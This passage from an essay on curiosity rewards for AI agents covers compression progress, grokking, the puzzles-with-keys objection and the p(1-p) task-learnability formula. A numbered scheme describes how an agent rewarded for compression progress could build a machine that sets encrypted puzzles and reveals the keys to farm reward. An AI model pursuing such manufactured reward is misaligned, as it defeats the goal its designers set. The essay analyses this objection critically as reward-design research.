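The exact figure also depends on the length of the data. Each further bit without a breakthrough halves the probability, so after 10 bits it is about a thousandth of its original value. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that the time since the last breakthrough matters much more than the size or number of earlier ones. They also ran about 2.5 billion short programs on three simple kinds of computer, and the average remaining progress again shrank as the wait grew longer.

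These results support the usual practice of leaving a task once progress stops. But they are about averages, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that a long wait is worthwhile for some data.

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is an example from neural networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The full table has about 9,300 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Within about 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of those right, but it showed little ability to work out the others until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

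For most of that time, the table would have looked to a curious agent like the card of random digits. The agent would have memorised the entries it practised and made no progress on the rest. Testing on unseen entries keeps an agent from wasting time on the card, but here it would have made the agent give up on the table before the insight came.

Seeking surprise wouldn't solve the problem. The unseen entries would keep a surprise-seeking agent at the division table until it found the rule, but they would also keep it at a table of random numbers forever.

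A more promising reply is that the network was making progress that its answers didn't show. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a network that learned addition on a similar clock. They found that it had been gradually building a general method well before its answers to unseen problems improved. Blad and colleagues based their reward on a model's weights to catch such cases. But Nanda and colleagues could track the hidden progress because they had already worked out what the finished network did, which an agent can't do for a problem it hasn't solved.

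Finzi and colleagues found another late jump with rule 54. One type of model predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate steps. The second type did worse with little compute but suddenly did better past a certain threshold, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. An agent that compared the two approaches early on would have abandoned the better one. The estimated epiplexity also fell sharply at the threshold because one short rule had replaced many partial patterns, so an insight can reduce the amount of structure a learner needs to store.

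These cases are a stronger objection to using recent progress as a reward than to treating learning as the aim of curiosity. Suppose a problem offers a 1% chance per hour of an insight worth 1,000 bits. The expected progress is 10 bits per hour, but the agent has a 78% chance of making none in 25 hours. An agent that relies on its recent results will probably leave for a task that yields a steady 2 bits per hour, even though its expected learning is higher if it stays.

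However, the agent needs evidence that the insight is possible to have a good reason to keep working on a problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that the content of the problem can provide this evidence. A mathematical proof deserves more patience than a string known to be mostly noise, because further work on similar problems has succeeded before.

### Puzzles that come with their own keys

An agent might also manufacture progress. Schmidhuber gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which he proposed gains in compression as the goal for an AI. According to Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, he expected this goal to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected from the audience that an AI could do better with a machine that sets encrypted puzzles and then gives away the keys. The trick might work as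 follows:

1. The machine picks a random 128-bit key and uses it to encrypt a million zeros.
2. The agent observes a million bits that look random, and can't shorten its record of them.
3. The machine reveals the key.
4. The agent replaces the million bits with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros. If this takes 1,000 bits, it earns a reward of 999,000.
5. The machine picks a new key and starts again.

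The agent that discovered the pixel's rhythm earned 950 bits in total, so a single puzzle yields about a thousand times as much. The puzzles also stay rewarding after the agent understands the trick, because it still can't guess the next key.

Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data seems to allow an agent to make that data itself. Yudkowsky's account doesn't record any answer from Schmidhuber. In a later talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky used the exchange to argue that people are bad at foreseeing what would maximise a simple goal.

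Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which an agent observes 2n pseudorandom bits and then looks up the n-bit seed. The objection no longer applies if running time is ignored. The agent can then use a program that tries every seed against the start of the sequence, and so describe the whole sequence in about n bits before looking up the seed.

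One of Schmidhuber's formulas counts the logarithm of a program's running time along with the bits it stores. Looks calculates that the seed then saves at most about log n bits, but this seems to leave out the part of the sequence that the program must store to identify the right seed. If n is 128, that part is about 128 bits, and trying 2¹²⁸ seeds adds at least another 128. The total is no lower than for storing all 256 bits, so looking up the seed still saves about 128.

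Looks accepts that the objection applies to agents with limited computing power, the kind the theory is about. The proposed solution is to weight progress by the importance of the data, so that an agent gets more reward for understanding faces or books than for decoding pseudorandom bits. This would stop the trick, but someone would then have to specify what is important, which a general theory of curiosity was supposed to avoid.

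A simpler remedy is to test the agent on new data. Learning the key lets it greatly shorten its record of the last puzzle but doesn't help it predict the next one. Measuring epiplexity would lead to the same conclusion, because the only structure in a series of these puzzles is the cipher and the fact that the encrypted text is always zeros, which a short program can describe however many puzzles there are.

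But an agent could get around the test by making puzzles with simple new rules that it can learn from examples. Its predictions would then improve on unseen cases, and it could invent another rule each time it learned one. People who do crosswords or play video games behave a little like this, and surely they sometimes enjoy finding things out.

Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger against making compression progress a powerful AI's only goal than against defining curiosity as learning. An agent can be curious about trivial things, so a designer who wants it to study the world instead has to give it another reason to do so.

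### Success rates and coin flips

Designers of training programmes for AI agents face a related problem when they choose which tasks an agent should practise. Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score a task's learnability as

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's current success rate. The score is zero for a task the agent always fails or always completes, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The idea is that an agent needs some successes to learn from and some failures to correct.

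Rutherford and colleagues tested the method on JaxNav, a simulated navigation task. Agents trained with it did about as well as those trained by other methods on average across all levels, but better on the levels that caused the most trouble. Another method, which scored levels by the failure rate, 1 − p, also did well when given only solvable levels, but it did badly when the researchers included impossible ones, because it kept choosing them.

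Seeking failure thus causes the same kind of trouble as seeking prediction error, and p(1 − p) corrects only part of it. The formula is also the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that is halfway to mastering a task from one that succeeds or fails at random:

| Task | Success rate | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
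| Mastered | Stays at 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | Stays at 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 50% and rising | 0.5 | 0.25 | Positive |
| Reward decided by a coin flip | Stays at 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difficult but learnable | 5% and rising | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive |

If the door to a prize opens on half of all attempts, whatever the agent does, the level will always get the top score, five times as high as that of a difficult level on which the agent has just begun to improve. The method probably works in JaxNav because success there depends mainly on skill, much as surprise works in games with little randomness.

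A designer can avoid the coin flip by tracking how the success rate changes, but with thousands of possible tasks, the agent has to make a great many attempts because it must try each one repeatedly. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reduces this burden for agents built on language models, whose goals are written in words. The system learns how goals are related in meaning and uses this to estimate the agent's progress on each one. For instance, if the agent is getting better at growing carrots, the system might predict progress on growing potatoes before the agent has tried it. Earlier methods had trouble with large numbers of goals or needed experts to sort them into groups. The agent used MAGELLAN's estimates to guide its practice and mastered every goal in a large set.

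A similar approach can help choose text for training language models. Finzi and colleagues analyse Adaptive Data Optimization, which favours the kinds of text on which a model's loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on later tests when trained on text chosen this way than when trained with ordinary sampling, and the chosen text had higher estimated epiplexity.

Both methods should lose interest in a coin flip once they have enough data, but relying on similarity could cause mistakes early on. A game of chance may sound a lot like a game of skill, so the agent would have to play it for a while to find out that practice doesn't help.
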